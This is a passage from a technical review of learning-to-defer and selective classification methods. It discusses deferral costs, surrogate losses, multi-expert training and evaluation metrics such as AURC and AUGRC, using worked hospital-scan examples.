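The one-versus-all method did 13% better than random assignment in the last row and 5% worse in the first, although the second difference is within the margin of error. DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every row, but in the first it was indistinguishable from random assignment. When false alarms had the lowest cost, the models of the analysts ranked the analysts' chances of being right worse than chance. This is probably because almost all of the weight was on missed frauds, which made up about 0.3% of the analysts' decisions in those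 settings. Each analyst had 2,900 past decisions, so perhaps nine were missed frauds, or about 80 for the whole team. The one-versus-all method has to model each analyst from her own decisions, while DeCCaF trains a single model on the decisions of all nine.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the price, however, because Alves and colleagues generated a new team of analysts for each of the six settings, with skills that depended on the cost of a false alarm. They acknowledge that the settings are not strictly comparable. A cleaner test would have kept the same analysts and changed only the costs.

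Leaving out the handling price did not affect the comparison of the three assignment methods, because each passed about 90% of the alerts to analysts and a charge per alert would have added the same amount to all of them. The price does matter when comparing these methods with the classifier alone. In the first row, DeCCaF saved 0.17 missed frauds per 100 alerts but needed 90 human reviews, which is worthwhile only if a missed fraud costs more than about 530 reviews. In the third row, where it saved 3.88, the threshold is 23 reviews.

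### One stated price or a range?

Condessa and colleagues write that a cost function for the problem at hand, if one exists, is the ideal measure of performance. The reason to state a price is that policies like A and B cannot be ranked without one. A researcher who reports classification quality instead is still using a price of one half, though readers may not notice.

The objection is that nobody knows the right price. Franc and colleagues note that a price is difficult to define when errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as patients harmed and minutes worked. Condessa and colleagues also doubt that anyone can design a cost function for every problem. A researcher who publishes a method for many hospitals is even less able to set one. On this view, the researcher should report results over a range of prices and let each hospital find its own.

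Soen and colleagues' 2026 accuracy-deferral curves cover a range of deferral prices without stating them, but a reader can recover the prices if the vertical axis shows system accuracy. At a handling price c, all points on a line that rises by c for each unit of deferral have the same total cost. At c = 0.15, for example, a policy must gain 1.5 percentage points of accuracy to offset the price of deferring another 10% of cases. The best threshold is where the highest such line touches the curve, and the deferral rate at that point usually differs between methods. The two-stage method that did well on the PathMNIST images below a deferral rate of about 30% is therefore likely to suit users with a high price, but the point where the curves cross doesn't show how high that price must be. The data made at least as much difference as the price in these tests. On clean data, most methods performed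 similarly. One method, which predicts where the expert will be right and the classifier wrong, was among the best with a specialist expert on skin images but failed with a specialist on PathMNIST.

Comparing policies at a single price gives a definite winner, but only for users whose price is close to it, and a researcher who chooses the price after seeing the results can favour a preferred method. Using a range of prices avoids both problems but leaves some comparisons undecided. The researcher must also judge which prices are realistic to set the limits of the range.

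The invented example shows how much the choice can matter. For each price, the table gives the lowest cost the hospital can reach with either deferral score if it may defer 0, 100, 400 or all 1,000 scans.

| Full price ρ | A's score: scans deferred | Cost | B's score: scans deferred | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 60 | 400 | 70 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 135 |
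| 0.50 | 100 | 140 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

A's score is never worse, but its advantage varies from 0 to 15 errors. At both ends of the price range, the hospital defers either every case or none, so the choice of score doesn't affect the result. A paper that tested only ρ = 0.70 would report no difference.

Break-even prices are easier for the reader to use than either a single price or a full plot. A hospital manager can choose between policies A and B by deciding whether preventing a wrong diagnosis is worth more than 40 minutes of a radiologist's time, without knowing what a wrong diagnosis costs.

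## Why do trained methods end up deferring such different shares of cases?

An engineer who ranks scans by a deferral score can choose any deferral rate. Many published methods skip that step and train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so researchers learn the deferral rate only after training. As a result, four methods trained on the same CIFAR-10H photographs deferred from 6% to 63% of them, with nearly equal system accuracy.

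### Deferral as one more output

A neural network that sorts scans into classes has one output per class, and its answer is the class with the highest output. Mozannar and Sontag added one more output, for deferral. If that output is the highest, the scan goes to the radiologist.

Ideally, training would minimise the number of scans the system gets wrong. But a small adjustment to the network usually leaves every decision unchanged, so the error count doesn't show which adjustments help. Researchers instead minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. For a scan with correct diagnosis y, Mozannar and Sontag's loss is

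−log p(y) − [expert right] × log p(defer).

Here the p's are the network's outputs, rescaled to add up to 1, and the bracket is 1 if the radiologist read that scan correctly and 0 if not. The first term pushes up the output for the correct diagnosis. The second pushes up the deferral output, but only on scans the radiologist got right. Since the outputs add up to 1, raising one of these leaves less for the other.

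Suppose 80% of scans of a certain kind show pneumonia, and the radiologist is right on 95% of all scans of that kind. The loss is lowest when the outputs for "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "defer" are proportional to 0.80, 0.20 and 0.95, which makes them 41%, 10% and 49%. The system defers because "defer" has the largest output, and this is the best decision if we ignore the radiologist's time. Researchers call a surrogate loss *consistent* if minimising it perfectly leads to the best decision on every case.

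Training with a consistent loss can still produce very different deferral rates. This loss includes no penalty for deferring, so the system should defer even if the expert is only slightly more likely to be right than the program. When the two are about equally good on many cases, small training errors can move a large share of those cases from one to the other while hardly changing system accuracy.

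Mozannar and Sontag also offer a way to encourage or discourage deferral. They multiply the first term by a weight α on scans that the expert reads correctly. An α below 1 puts less weight on learning to classify those scans, so the network defers more of them. With accurate estimates and a radiologist who is right on 95% of any group of scans, the effect would be as follows.

| α | The system defers a scan if the program's chance of being right is below |
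|---|---|
| 0.9 | any value (it defers every scan) |
| 1 | 95% |
| 1.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 49% |

With this radiologist, setting α to 1.2 has about the same effect as a penalty of 0.15 per deferred case. Mozannar and Sontag recommend tuning α, which usually means trying several values and keeping the one with the best result. If researchers judge by system accuracy alone, they may pick an α that gives a very high deferral rate.

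Mozannar and Sontag give an example that shows why it can help to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Their classifier can only separate classes with a straight line, and the data contain two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, where no straight line can separate the classes, while a line works well for the smaller group. A classifier trained alone on all the data would probably draw a line that suits neither group. Joint training can fit the line to the smaller group and send the whole larger group to the expert. The system then defers at least half of all cases, which is the right choice if the expert's time is free.

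### How a handling price can weaken the classifier

Mozannar and Sontag's general loss can include a penalty c for consulting the expert. It weights each possible decision by the highest possible penalty minus the penalty for that decision. The highest possible penalty is 1 + c, for consulting an expert who then gets the case wrong. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) showed that this weighting has an unwanted side effect.

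| Decision | Cost | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right class | 0 | 1 + c |
| Each wrong class | 1 | c |
| Defer, expert right | c | 1 |
| Defer, expert wrong | 1 + c | 0 |

If deferral has no penalty (c = 0), the wrong classes have no weight. At c = 0.1, each wrong class has a weight of 0.1, so training pushes up the outputs for wrong classes as well as the right one. This is a form of *label smoothing*, which trains a classifier as if every class had some chance of being correct.

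The effect grows with the number of classes. The next table shows the outputs that minimise the loss at c = 0.1 when the right class is certain from the image and the expert is wrong.

| Number of classes | Output for the right class | Output for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 10 | 55% | 5% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The right class still ranks first, so the loss is consistent. But with 100 classes, the right class leads by only nine percentage points, and a network trained on a limited number of images can easily rank a wrong class first. Such a network *underfits*, meaning that it makes many errors even on its training images.

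Narasimhan and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-100, with a small network as the classifier and a larger one as the expert. As they raised the penalty for deferring from 0 towards 1, the small network became less accurate on its training images and spread its probability over more classes.

Underfitting makes the expert look better than it should, because the system compares the expert with a weakened classifier. The smoothing also narrows the gap between answering and deferring. Suppose there are 100 classes, the penalty for deferring is 0.1, and both the classifier and the expert could be certain of the right answer. The classifier should answer, because deferring would add the penalty without improving accuracy. But the best outputs are 9.2% for the right class and 8.3% for deferral, so an error of one percentage point can send the case to the expert. A penalty meant to discourage deferral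 can therefore cause some unnecessary deferrals.

In their tests, higher penalties for deferring still went with lower deferral rates overall. But at high penalties, the jointly trained systems were much less accurate than the same small network trained in the ordinary way without deferral.

Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that Mozannar and Sontag's original version is less affected. It calculates the highest possible cost separately for each case, which removes the smoothing from cases the expert gets right. The smoothing remains on cases the expert gets wrong, where a good classifier matters most.

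### More experts, weaker classifiers

With several experts, the classifier can underfit even if deferral carries no penalty. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trace this to the usual losses, where each expert has a separate deferral output and every expert who is right on a case adds a term. The best output for a class is then its true probability divided by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies.

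For example, suppose the right class has a probability of 90%, the next most likely class has 10%, and every expert is right 75% of the time. With one expert, we divide by 1.75, so the outputs for the two classes are 51% and 6%. With 20 experts, we divide by 16, so the outputs are 5.6% and 0.6%, and the right class's lead shrinks from 46 points to 5.

In theory, adding experts can't make the best possible system worse, because the system can ignore them. Liu and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and simulated dog experts to test what happens in training. Each expert specialised in five breeds. It was right on 88% of photographs of those breeds (85% in another passage of the paper) and 75% of photographs of other dogs, and it guessed on everything else. The results below are averages over three runs.

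| Training loss | Experts | System error | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4 | 42.7% | 10.9% |
| Softmax | 20 | 48.0% | 11.5% |
| One-versus-all | 4 | 45.8% | 11.6% |
| One-versus-all | 20 | 66.6% | 16.1% |
| Softmax with PiCCE | 4 | 42.1% | 10.2% |
| Softmax with PiCCE | 20 | 41.3% | 10.0% |

Their solution, PiCCE, counts only one expert for each training case, the one with the highest output among those who were right. The number we divide by then cannot exceed 2, however many experts there are.

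Dogs make up 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a deferral rate of about 12% is reasonable for a system with dog experts. With the softmax loss, the deferral rate stayed close to that, but system error rose by more than five points because the classifier had become less accurate on the cases it did not defer. A comparison at equal deferral rates would have shown the higher error but not its cause, so researchers also need to report the classifier's accuracy on all cases.

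With human experts, the deferral rate itself changed. Liu and colleagues used microscope images that eight professional annotators had sorted into three classes. When the researchers increased the number of annotators from two to eight, the system trained with the softmax loss deferred 56% of images instead of 39%, and its error rose from 15.2% to 16.7%. With all eight annotators, the one-versus-all system had the same error but deferred only 42%. Softmax with PiCCE deferred 39% and had an error of 13.4%.

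### When heavy deferral lowers system accuracy

These tests compared jointly trained systems with one another. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) also included in their comparison an ordinary classifier trained without any experts. One of their datasets was Covertype, where a program predicts which of seven types of forest covers a piece of land from data such as elevation and soil type.

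The experts were five other trained models, including one that specialised in low ground and one in high ground. The best expert was right on 84.8% of cases, well below the ordinary classifier's 92.9%. But for 94.6% of cases, at least one of the five experts was right, so a system that chose well among them could gain from deferring.

Montreuil and colleagues compared the ordinary classifier with six jointly trained systems. One used a 2025 loss by Mao and co-workers, and another used a loss that Montreuil and colleagues designed. This second loss trains the class outputs as in an ordinary classifier and gives each expert a separate output that estimates whether that expert will be right. The class and expert outputs no longer have to add up to 1 together, so raising one doesn't force the other down. The table includes the score each classifier would have had if it had answered every case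 itself.

| Method | Deferred | Classifier accuracy on all cases | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Separate outputs (Montreuil and colleagues) | 28.8% | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| PiCCE | 55.1% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| One-versus-all | 56.3% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Asymmetric softmax (Cao and colleagues) | 56.1% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| Softmax | 90.2% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
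| Mao and co-workers | 100% | 35.1% | 87.7% |

Five of the six trained systems deferred more than half of all cases, and all five were less accurate than the ordinary classifier, which deferred none. On these results, the ordinary classifier is better than those five at any handling price, and this comparison doesn't require adjusting any thresholds.

The accuracy loss comes partly from weaker classifiers and partly from the deferrals. On its own, the softmax system's classifier would have been right on 90.7% of all cases, 2.2 points below the ordinary classifier. Deferring 90% of cases lowered the system's accuracy by another 0.8 points.

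The method with separate outputs had the highest system accuracy, and Montreuil and colleagues present it as the only trained system that improved on the ordinary classifier. But its own classifier would have been right on 94.1% of cases without deferring any, which is 0.7 points higher than the system's accuracy. Dividing that difference by the share of cases deferred shows that the experts were about 2.4 points less accurate on those cases than the classifier would have been. The improvement came from a better classifier, and deferral reduced it. Montreuil and colleagues criticise other methods for the same problem on another dataset, calling deferral harmful when system accuracy falls below classifier accuracy.

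Two of their other tests show that heavy deferral can lower or raise system accuracy, depending on the experts. One used the CIFAR-10 photographs with 32 simulated experts, whose accuracy ranged from just under 40% to about 70%. The weaker experts added nothing, because they were right only on images that the stronger ones also got right. The other used CIFAR-10H with 20 human annotators, and a system that deferred every image was right on about 95% of them.

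| Experts | Method | Deferred | Classifier accuracy on all cases | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Ordinary classifier | 0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Weak | Softmax | 69.5% | 87.2% | 71.2% |
| Weak | Separate outputs | 4.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| Strong | Ordinary classifier | 0% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Strong | Softmax | 81.7% | 74.2% | 95.1% |
| Strong | Asymmetric softmax | 99.8% | 47.0% | 94.9% |
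| Strong | Separate outputs | 47.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |

With weak experts, the softmax system lost 16 points by deferring. With strong experts, the asymmetric softmax system looks successful because it deferred almost every image, although its classifier was right on only 47% of images on average. In the earlier CIFAR-10H test by Cao and colleagues, asymmetric softmax deferred only 5.8% of images, so a method that defers rarely in one experiment may defer often in another.

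Many of the "human" answers in this test may be estimates, because annotators could qualify by labelling as few as 200 of the 10,000 images, and the researchers filled in any missing answers with estimates.

### Training once and setting the threshold afterwards

To compare methods at the same deferral rate, researchers must be able to set that rate. *Post-hoc* methods allow this because they add the deferral rule after training the classifier.

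Narasimhan and colleagues propose two. The first trains a network as if deferral were free and uses it to estimate the classifier's and the expert's chances of being right on each case. The system then defers a case if the expert's chance is higher by more than the handling price. Because the price plays no part in training, it can't cause label smoothing, and a single trained network works for every price. (For a single expert, the training loss is the same as the one with separate outputs that Montreuil and colleagues proposed four years later, apart from how much weight it gives the expert.)

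The second method keeps the classifier fixed and retrains only the deferral output for each deferral penalty. It did better than the first on artificial data, where a linear classifier couldn't estimate its own chances of being correct well. On photographs, the first method did slightly better. Both methods did better than joint training at most deferral rates, especially low ones.

Soen and colleagues leave the classifier and the expert unchanged and train a separate scorer. They give each labelled case two weights, one that is high if the classifier does well on it and one that is high if the expert does. This produces two weighted versions of the same data, and the scorer learns to tell which version a case is more likely to come from. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, a wrong answer gets about 14% of the weight of a right one at the setting used in their main tests. A case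 that both get right, or both get wrong, has equal weights and pulls the score towards the middle. The system defers the cases that look most typical of the version weighted towards the expert. The method is called density-ratio loss, after the ratio between the two versions.

Soen and colleagues can reach any deferral rate by setting a threshold on a score. They point out that without such a score, researchers might have to train a new deferral rule for every penalty for deferring that they try.

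Researchers can also treat a jointly trained network this way. They subtract its highest class output from its deferral output, rank the cases by the difference, and defer the top 10% or any other share. Narasimhan and colleagues credit Verma and Nalisnick with a version of this for systems that have a fixed limit on deferrals.

Capping deferrals after training may handicap methods designed for a single deferral penalty. In Mozannar and Sontag's two-group example, joint training produces a line that suits only the smaller group. A 10% cap on deferrals then forces the classifier to label most of the larger group, which it never learned to separate. A system trained with that cap from the start might have drawn a different line. The same problem probably contributed to the very high errors on CIFAR-10H when Cao and colleagues capped the deferrals of systems trained without a cap.

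Researchers can answer this objection by also comparing the methods at the deferral rate each was designed for. Suppose policy B came from a jointly trained system designed to defer 400 of the 1,000 scans. The engineers can leave B unchanged and set the threshold on policy A's score so that it also defers 400. With the radiologist who is 95% accurate, system accuracy is then 96.0% for A and 95.0% for B, so B is less accurate even at the deferral rate it was designed for. If B had been more accurate than A at 400 deferrals but less accurate at 100, a hospital that planned to defer 400 scans could still reasonably choose B.

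A more thorough approach is to retrain the joint methods for each price. Narasimhan and colleagues did this on their artificial data for prices from 0 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05, and plotted each system's accuracy against the share of cases it deferred. This took 11 training runs per method in each of 250 trials. Retraining the deferral output after training the classifier still matched or beat the joint methods at most deferral rates.

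## Can one number summarise the whole accuracy-deferral curve?

Comparing 13 deferral scores on six datasets produces 78 curves. Most papers therefore reduce each curve to one number, usually an area, which is an average over deferral rates. The choice of what to average can change which method ranks first.

### Averaging the error rate on kept cases

The *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC, is the average error rate among the kept cases over all deferral rates. In the earlier example with ten scans, the program's error rate on the kept scans was 30% with nothing deferred. Deferring one scan at a time changed the rate to 22%, 25%, 14%, 17%, 20% and 25%, and then to 0% when three, two and one scans were left. These ten rates average 15.3%, so the AURC is 0.153. Lower values are better, and random deferral would give 0.30 on average.

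Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected error rate on kept cases if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. AURC therefore gives a deferral rate of 95% as much weight as a rate of 5%.

Errors on more confident cases add more to the AURC. Suppose a program ranks 20 cases from most to least confident and gets the first one wrong. That error adds 1/1 to the error rate when the program keeps one case, 1/2 when it keeps two, and so on down to 1/20. It therefore adds (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) / 20 = 0.180 to the AURC. An error on the least confident case affects the error rate only when the program keeps all 20, so it adds just 0.0025.

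*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) expresses AURC as a weighted error rate. If G is the share of cases with confidence no higher than a given case's, an error on that case has weight −ln(1 − G). The weights average 1. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the edge of the most confident 1% has a weight of 4.6.

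### Averaging the undetected error rate

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, by Traub, Bungert and colleagues, proposes averaging the undetected error rate u instead. The result is the *area under the generalised risk-coverage curve*, or AUGRC. With 20 cases, an error contributes 1/20 to u at every coverage where the program keeps it. In first place it adds 0.05 to the AUGRC, and in last place it adds 0.0025, as before. In general, an error at rank t among N cases adds (N − t + 1)/N². (The paper prints N − t − 1, which seems to be a slip.)

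Moving an error down one place always lowers the AUGRC by the same amount, but moving an error from first to second place lowers the AURC 19 times as much as moving it from 19th to 20th.

The difference is easiest to see alongside a third measure, AUROC_f (the f stands for "failure"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A confidence score that always ranks right answers above wrong ones has an AUROC_f of 1, and a random score averages 0.5. The table shows three ways to rank 20 cases.

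| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC_f | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.0525 |
| 10 and 11 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.0525 |
| 9, 10 and 11 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.0825 |

The third system is less accurate than the first and ranks its answers worse, yet it has a better AURC because its most confident answer is right. Traub and colleagues constructed a similar example to argue that AURC is unsuitable for comparing methods.

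They also derived a formula for AUGRC, in which acc is the classifier's accuracy with no deferral:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

The formula follows from drawing two scans at random and using the program's confidence on the second as the threshold. AUGRC is the chance that the program gets the first scan wrong and keeps it. If the program gets the second scan right, this happens only when it is more confident in its wrong answer than in its right one, which gives the first term. If it gets both scans wrong, it is more confident on the first half the time, which gives the second term.

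For acc = 0.85 and AUROC_f = 0.85, the AUGRC is 0.15 × 0.1275 + 0.01125 = 0.030. Averaged over all deferral rates, the program would send out 30 unchecked errors per 1,000 scans, compared with 75 for random deferral and 11 for a perfect ordering. From these values, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers the AUGRC as much as raising AUROC_f by 0.02.

The next table shows the three measures for the deferral scores of policies A and B, assuming that errors are spread evenly between the thresholds at 100 and 400 deferrals.

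| Deferral score | AUROC_f | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.075 |
| Policy B's | 0.76 | 0.070 | 0.042 |
| Policy A's | 0.82 | 0.054 | 0.035 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

### Does the choice matter in practice?

In 2024, Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. They resampled the test images 500 times and found the rankings stable under both metrics.

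However, some of the scores were nearly tied. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, eight of the 13 methods averaged between 3.38 and 3.44 undetected errors per 1,000 images. A method could move several places in that ranking without users noticing a difference.

The researchers' clearest example compares two methods on CIFAR-10 photographs. One, DeepGamblers, trains a network with an extra output for abstaining. The other runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged answer is. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC_f, but a worse AURC. The cause was a handful of its 446 errors, including four among roughly the most confident 27% of its answers. The photographs behind these confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

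Label mistakes are a good reason to be careful with AURC. If a wrong label turned the program's most confident answer on the 1,000 scans into an error, policy A's AURC would rise by 0.0075 (14%), while its AUGRC would rise by 0.001 (3%).

The objection that AURC can improve while AUROC_f gets worse is less decisive. AUROC_f gives equal weight to every swap in the ranking between a right and a wrong answer. A researcher who thinks confident errors are worse, because almost no threshold would catch them, may want a measure that gives them more weight. AURC also averages the error rate among accepted answers, which a patient with an accepted answer would want to know. AUGRC is the more natural choice for a hospital that counts unchecked errors among all its patients.

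The question seems unsettled. Zhou and colleagues summarise the objection to AURC but continue to study the measure without answering the objection. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also use AURC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas, and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses AUGRC.

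Reporting AUGRC beside AUROC_f adds little when all the scores belong to one classifier. Accuracy is then fixed, so by the formula the two measures always rank the scores in the same order. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses AUROC_f and AURC, which can rank scores differently.

### Subtracting the ideal

A more accurate classifier improves both areas, and so does a better deferral score. To judge the score alone, researchers often subtract the AURC of a perfect ordering from the classifier's AURC and call the remainder *excess AURC*. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses excess AURC as its main measure and describes it as comparable across classifiers of different accuracy.

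Traub and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) depends on the classifier's error rate e as well as on how well the score orders cases. A random score has an AURC of e on average, while a perfect ordering has an AURC of e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

| Classifier accuracy | AURC, random score | AURC, perfect score | Excess AURC, random score |
|---|---|---|---|
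| 95% | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| 85% | 0.150 | 0.012 | 0.138 |
| 70% | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.250 |

All three scores are useless, but the excess AURC is five times higher for the least accurate classifier than for the most accurate one. Subtracting the ideal AURC makes the best possible value zero for every classifier, but the worse end of the scale still depends on the classifier's accuracy.

Some of the excess is also unavoidable. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that the perfect ordering is possible only if every error can be recognised in advance. If sick and healthy patients can produce identical scans, no score can separate the program's errors on those scans from its right answers. Rabanser and Papernot measure the gap to the ideal at each coverage, and the average of these gaps is the excess AURC.

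*Normalised AURC* divides the excess by the gap between random and perfect ordering, so it is 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a random one. This removes most of the effect of accuracy, but not all. If a score ranks half of the errors last and scatters the others at random among the right answers, AUROC_f is 0.75 whatever the classifier's accuracy, but normalised AURC is 0.51 at 95% accuracy and 0.54 at 70%. Normalised AURC also keeps AURC's heavy weight on confident errors.

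A higher *prediction rejection ratio* is better, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) describes a version in which someone answers every rejected case correctly, and says that the ratio doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. This is true when each answer is either right or wrong, because the ratio then equals 2 × AUROC_f − 1. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) uses the same version.

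*ReDAct* (2026), a study of language-model agents that defer to larger models, uses the same name for a ratio based on the average quality of the remaining answers. Over the full range of deferral rates, this ratio would be one minus the normalised AURC. The ratio for Policy A's score would be 0.64 under the first definition and 0.70 under the second, so readers can't compare two published ratios without checking that they use the same formula.

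### Areas that include the expert's answers

Unlike these measures, the *area under the deferral curve* uses the expert's actual answers, because it averages system accuracy, or system loss, over all deferral rates. With the radiologist who is right on 95% of any set of scans, the average system accuracy is 94.1% for policy A's score, 93.3% for B's and 90.0% for random deferral.

When the expert is equally accurate on every case, this area equals one minus the AUGRC, minus half the expert's error rate. A radiologist who is right on 99% of scans would raise all three averages by two points even if the program stayed the same. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) likewise warns that the area depends on the accuracy of the two models in a cascade.

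With either radiologist, the average gain over random deferral is 4.1 points for policy A's score and 3.3 for policy B's. If a radiologist's accuracy varies from case to case, the gain also reflects whether the program sends her the cases she is good at, which AUGRC can't measure.

*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) instead reports the gain as a percentage, comparing the area under each loss curve with that of random deferral. The systems it tests plan delivery-style tours or summarise news, and can hand over part of an answer to an expert. Using a percentage makes the result depend on the expert's accuracy again. Policy A's score lowers average system error by 40% compared with random deferral if the radiologist is 95% accurate, and by 51% if she is 99% accurate.

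Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain requires the correct upper bound. *Gatekeeper* (2025) draws an ideal curve that rises from the small model's accuracy to the large model's and stays there, and says that no strategy can exceed it. With the 95% radiologist, that curve would level off at 95%, but policy A's score reaches 96% at 400 deferrals. The bound holds only if the large model is never wrong on a case the small model gets right. The perfect-deferral curve, which *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* uses, avoids this problem.

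### Calculating an area from a limited test set

AURC computed on a test set estimates the program's AURC on all future cases. Zhou and colleagues show that the error of the usual estimate shrinks at a rate of about √(ln n / n) as the number of test cases, n, grows. The weights AURC gives to individual cases are highest, and least certain, for the most confident cases.

The researchers tested the calculation on batches of 8 to 1,024 cases. It was more reliable than SELE, a simpler approximation by Franc and colleagues, which tended to give values that were too low. But the two worked about equally well as training losses. After further training on CIFAR-10, a small network had an AURC of 0.050 with ordinary cross-entropy loss and 0.045 with either alternative.

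Papers also differ in how they handle details that can change a close result:

- **Tied scores.** *ShiftGuard* averages over every possible order of cases with the same score, whereas Soen and colleagues leave tied cases in the order in which they were evaluated.
- **The ends of the curve.** Adding up u at each coverage gives a slightly higher AUGRC than joining the points with straight lines. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* notes that this can change a comparison. The difference is the error rate divided by 2n, so it matters mainly for small test sets.
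- **Several test sets.** *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) splits its data into five parts and adjusts the confidence scores separately for each. A curve drawn from all five together can have a noticeably different AURC from the average of the five.

A comparison by AURC can depend on the range of coverages used, as Cochran (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*. The study repeats an experiment on predicting whether a language model has solved a maths problem. The original method flags an answer unless the model's uncertainty about it falls at every step of the reasoning. Cochran compared this with the model's uncertainty at the last step, using four models and two sets of problems. Uncertainty at the last step was the better predictor in all eight combinations by AUROC_f. By AURC it was better in six or seven,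 depending on the range of coverages, which the original paper did not state.

### What an average hides

Two curves can cross and still have nearly the same area. Suppose the engineers try a new deferral score on the program that makes 150 errors. The new score's first 100 deferrals catch 80 errors, compared with 60 for policy A's score. Its next 300 catch only 40, compared with 70.

| | Policy A's score | New score |
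|---|---|---|
| Errors kept with 100 scans deferred | 90 | 70 |
| Errors kept with 400 scans deferred | 20 | 30 |
| AURC | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| AUGRC | 0.0345 | 0.0350 |
| Average u, up to 40% deferred | 0.071 | 0.065 |

Policy A's score is better on both full areas, but a hospital that can defer only 100 scans would be left with 20 fewer errors if it used the new score.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. One policy had a lower rate of missed critical cases than another when it kept 50% to 70% of all cases, but a higher rate when it kept 80%, and its area was still better. The paper also says that a policy with a low area is safe at any threshold, which its own result contradicts.

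Areas under the curve also include deferral rates that nobody would choose. Under policy A's score, deferring all 1,000 scans instead of 400 removes 20 errors but adds 600 deferrals. This is worthwhile only if each deferral counts, in total, as less than 0.033 of an error, and the radiologist's own errors already make it count as at least 0.05. Yet deferral rates above 40% make up 60% of the range and contribute 37% of the score's AURC and 17% of its AUGRC.

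A *partial area* leaves out such rates. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some coverages are known to be irrelevant. In the last row of the table, the 40% limit reverses the ranking of the two scores. *ReDAct* stops at 50% rejection so that rejecting most of the answers can't inflate the measured quality.

As with a range of prices, researchers must choose the limits, preferably before they see the curves. A limit based on how many cases the experts can handle is easy to defend.

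AURC, AUGRC and AUROC_f also treat all errors alike when answers are simply right or wrong. AUGRC can use other measures of loss, but in *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider this only a partial solution, because tests of AUGRC didn't cover errors with very different consequences. They gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, based on language models' judgments, and averaged the resulting utility over all coverages.

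But their main comparison of 20 language models doesn't really test the ordering of answers. Most of the models don't provide confidence scores, so the researchers scored every answered question 1 and every refusal 0. All of a model's answers are then tied, and the area depends on which questions it answered and how well, much as a single operating point does.

Many papers now add results at a few fixed points on the curve. *ShiftGuard* gives the error rate at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage, and Abdaljalil and colleagues give it at 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, reports how many cases a system can keep while meeting a required error rate.

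A fixed point can also show that a target is impossible, which the area under the curve doesn't. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested eight small language models on patients with very rare diseases. The best model's first diagnosis was right in 4.6% of cases. If it answered only a tenth of the cases, it would be right on at most 46% of them, even with perfect selection. No deferral score could raise its accuracy to 50% at that deferral rate, so a hospital that required this would need a better model.

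## Which cases are deferred, and how well do experts handle them?

Deferral changes both the number and the mix of cases that the program decides. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia (the positives). It finds 60 of the positives and misses 40. Of the 900 healthy patients, it clears 880 and raises false alarms for 20. Engineers try two deferral scores, X and Y, and each defers 150 scans.

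| | No deferral | Kept with score X | Kept with score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives found | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Positives missed | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| False alarms | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 880 | 830 | 825 |
| Kept accuracy | 94.0% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Precision | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.9% | 100% | 70.0% |

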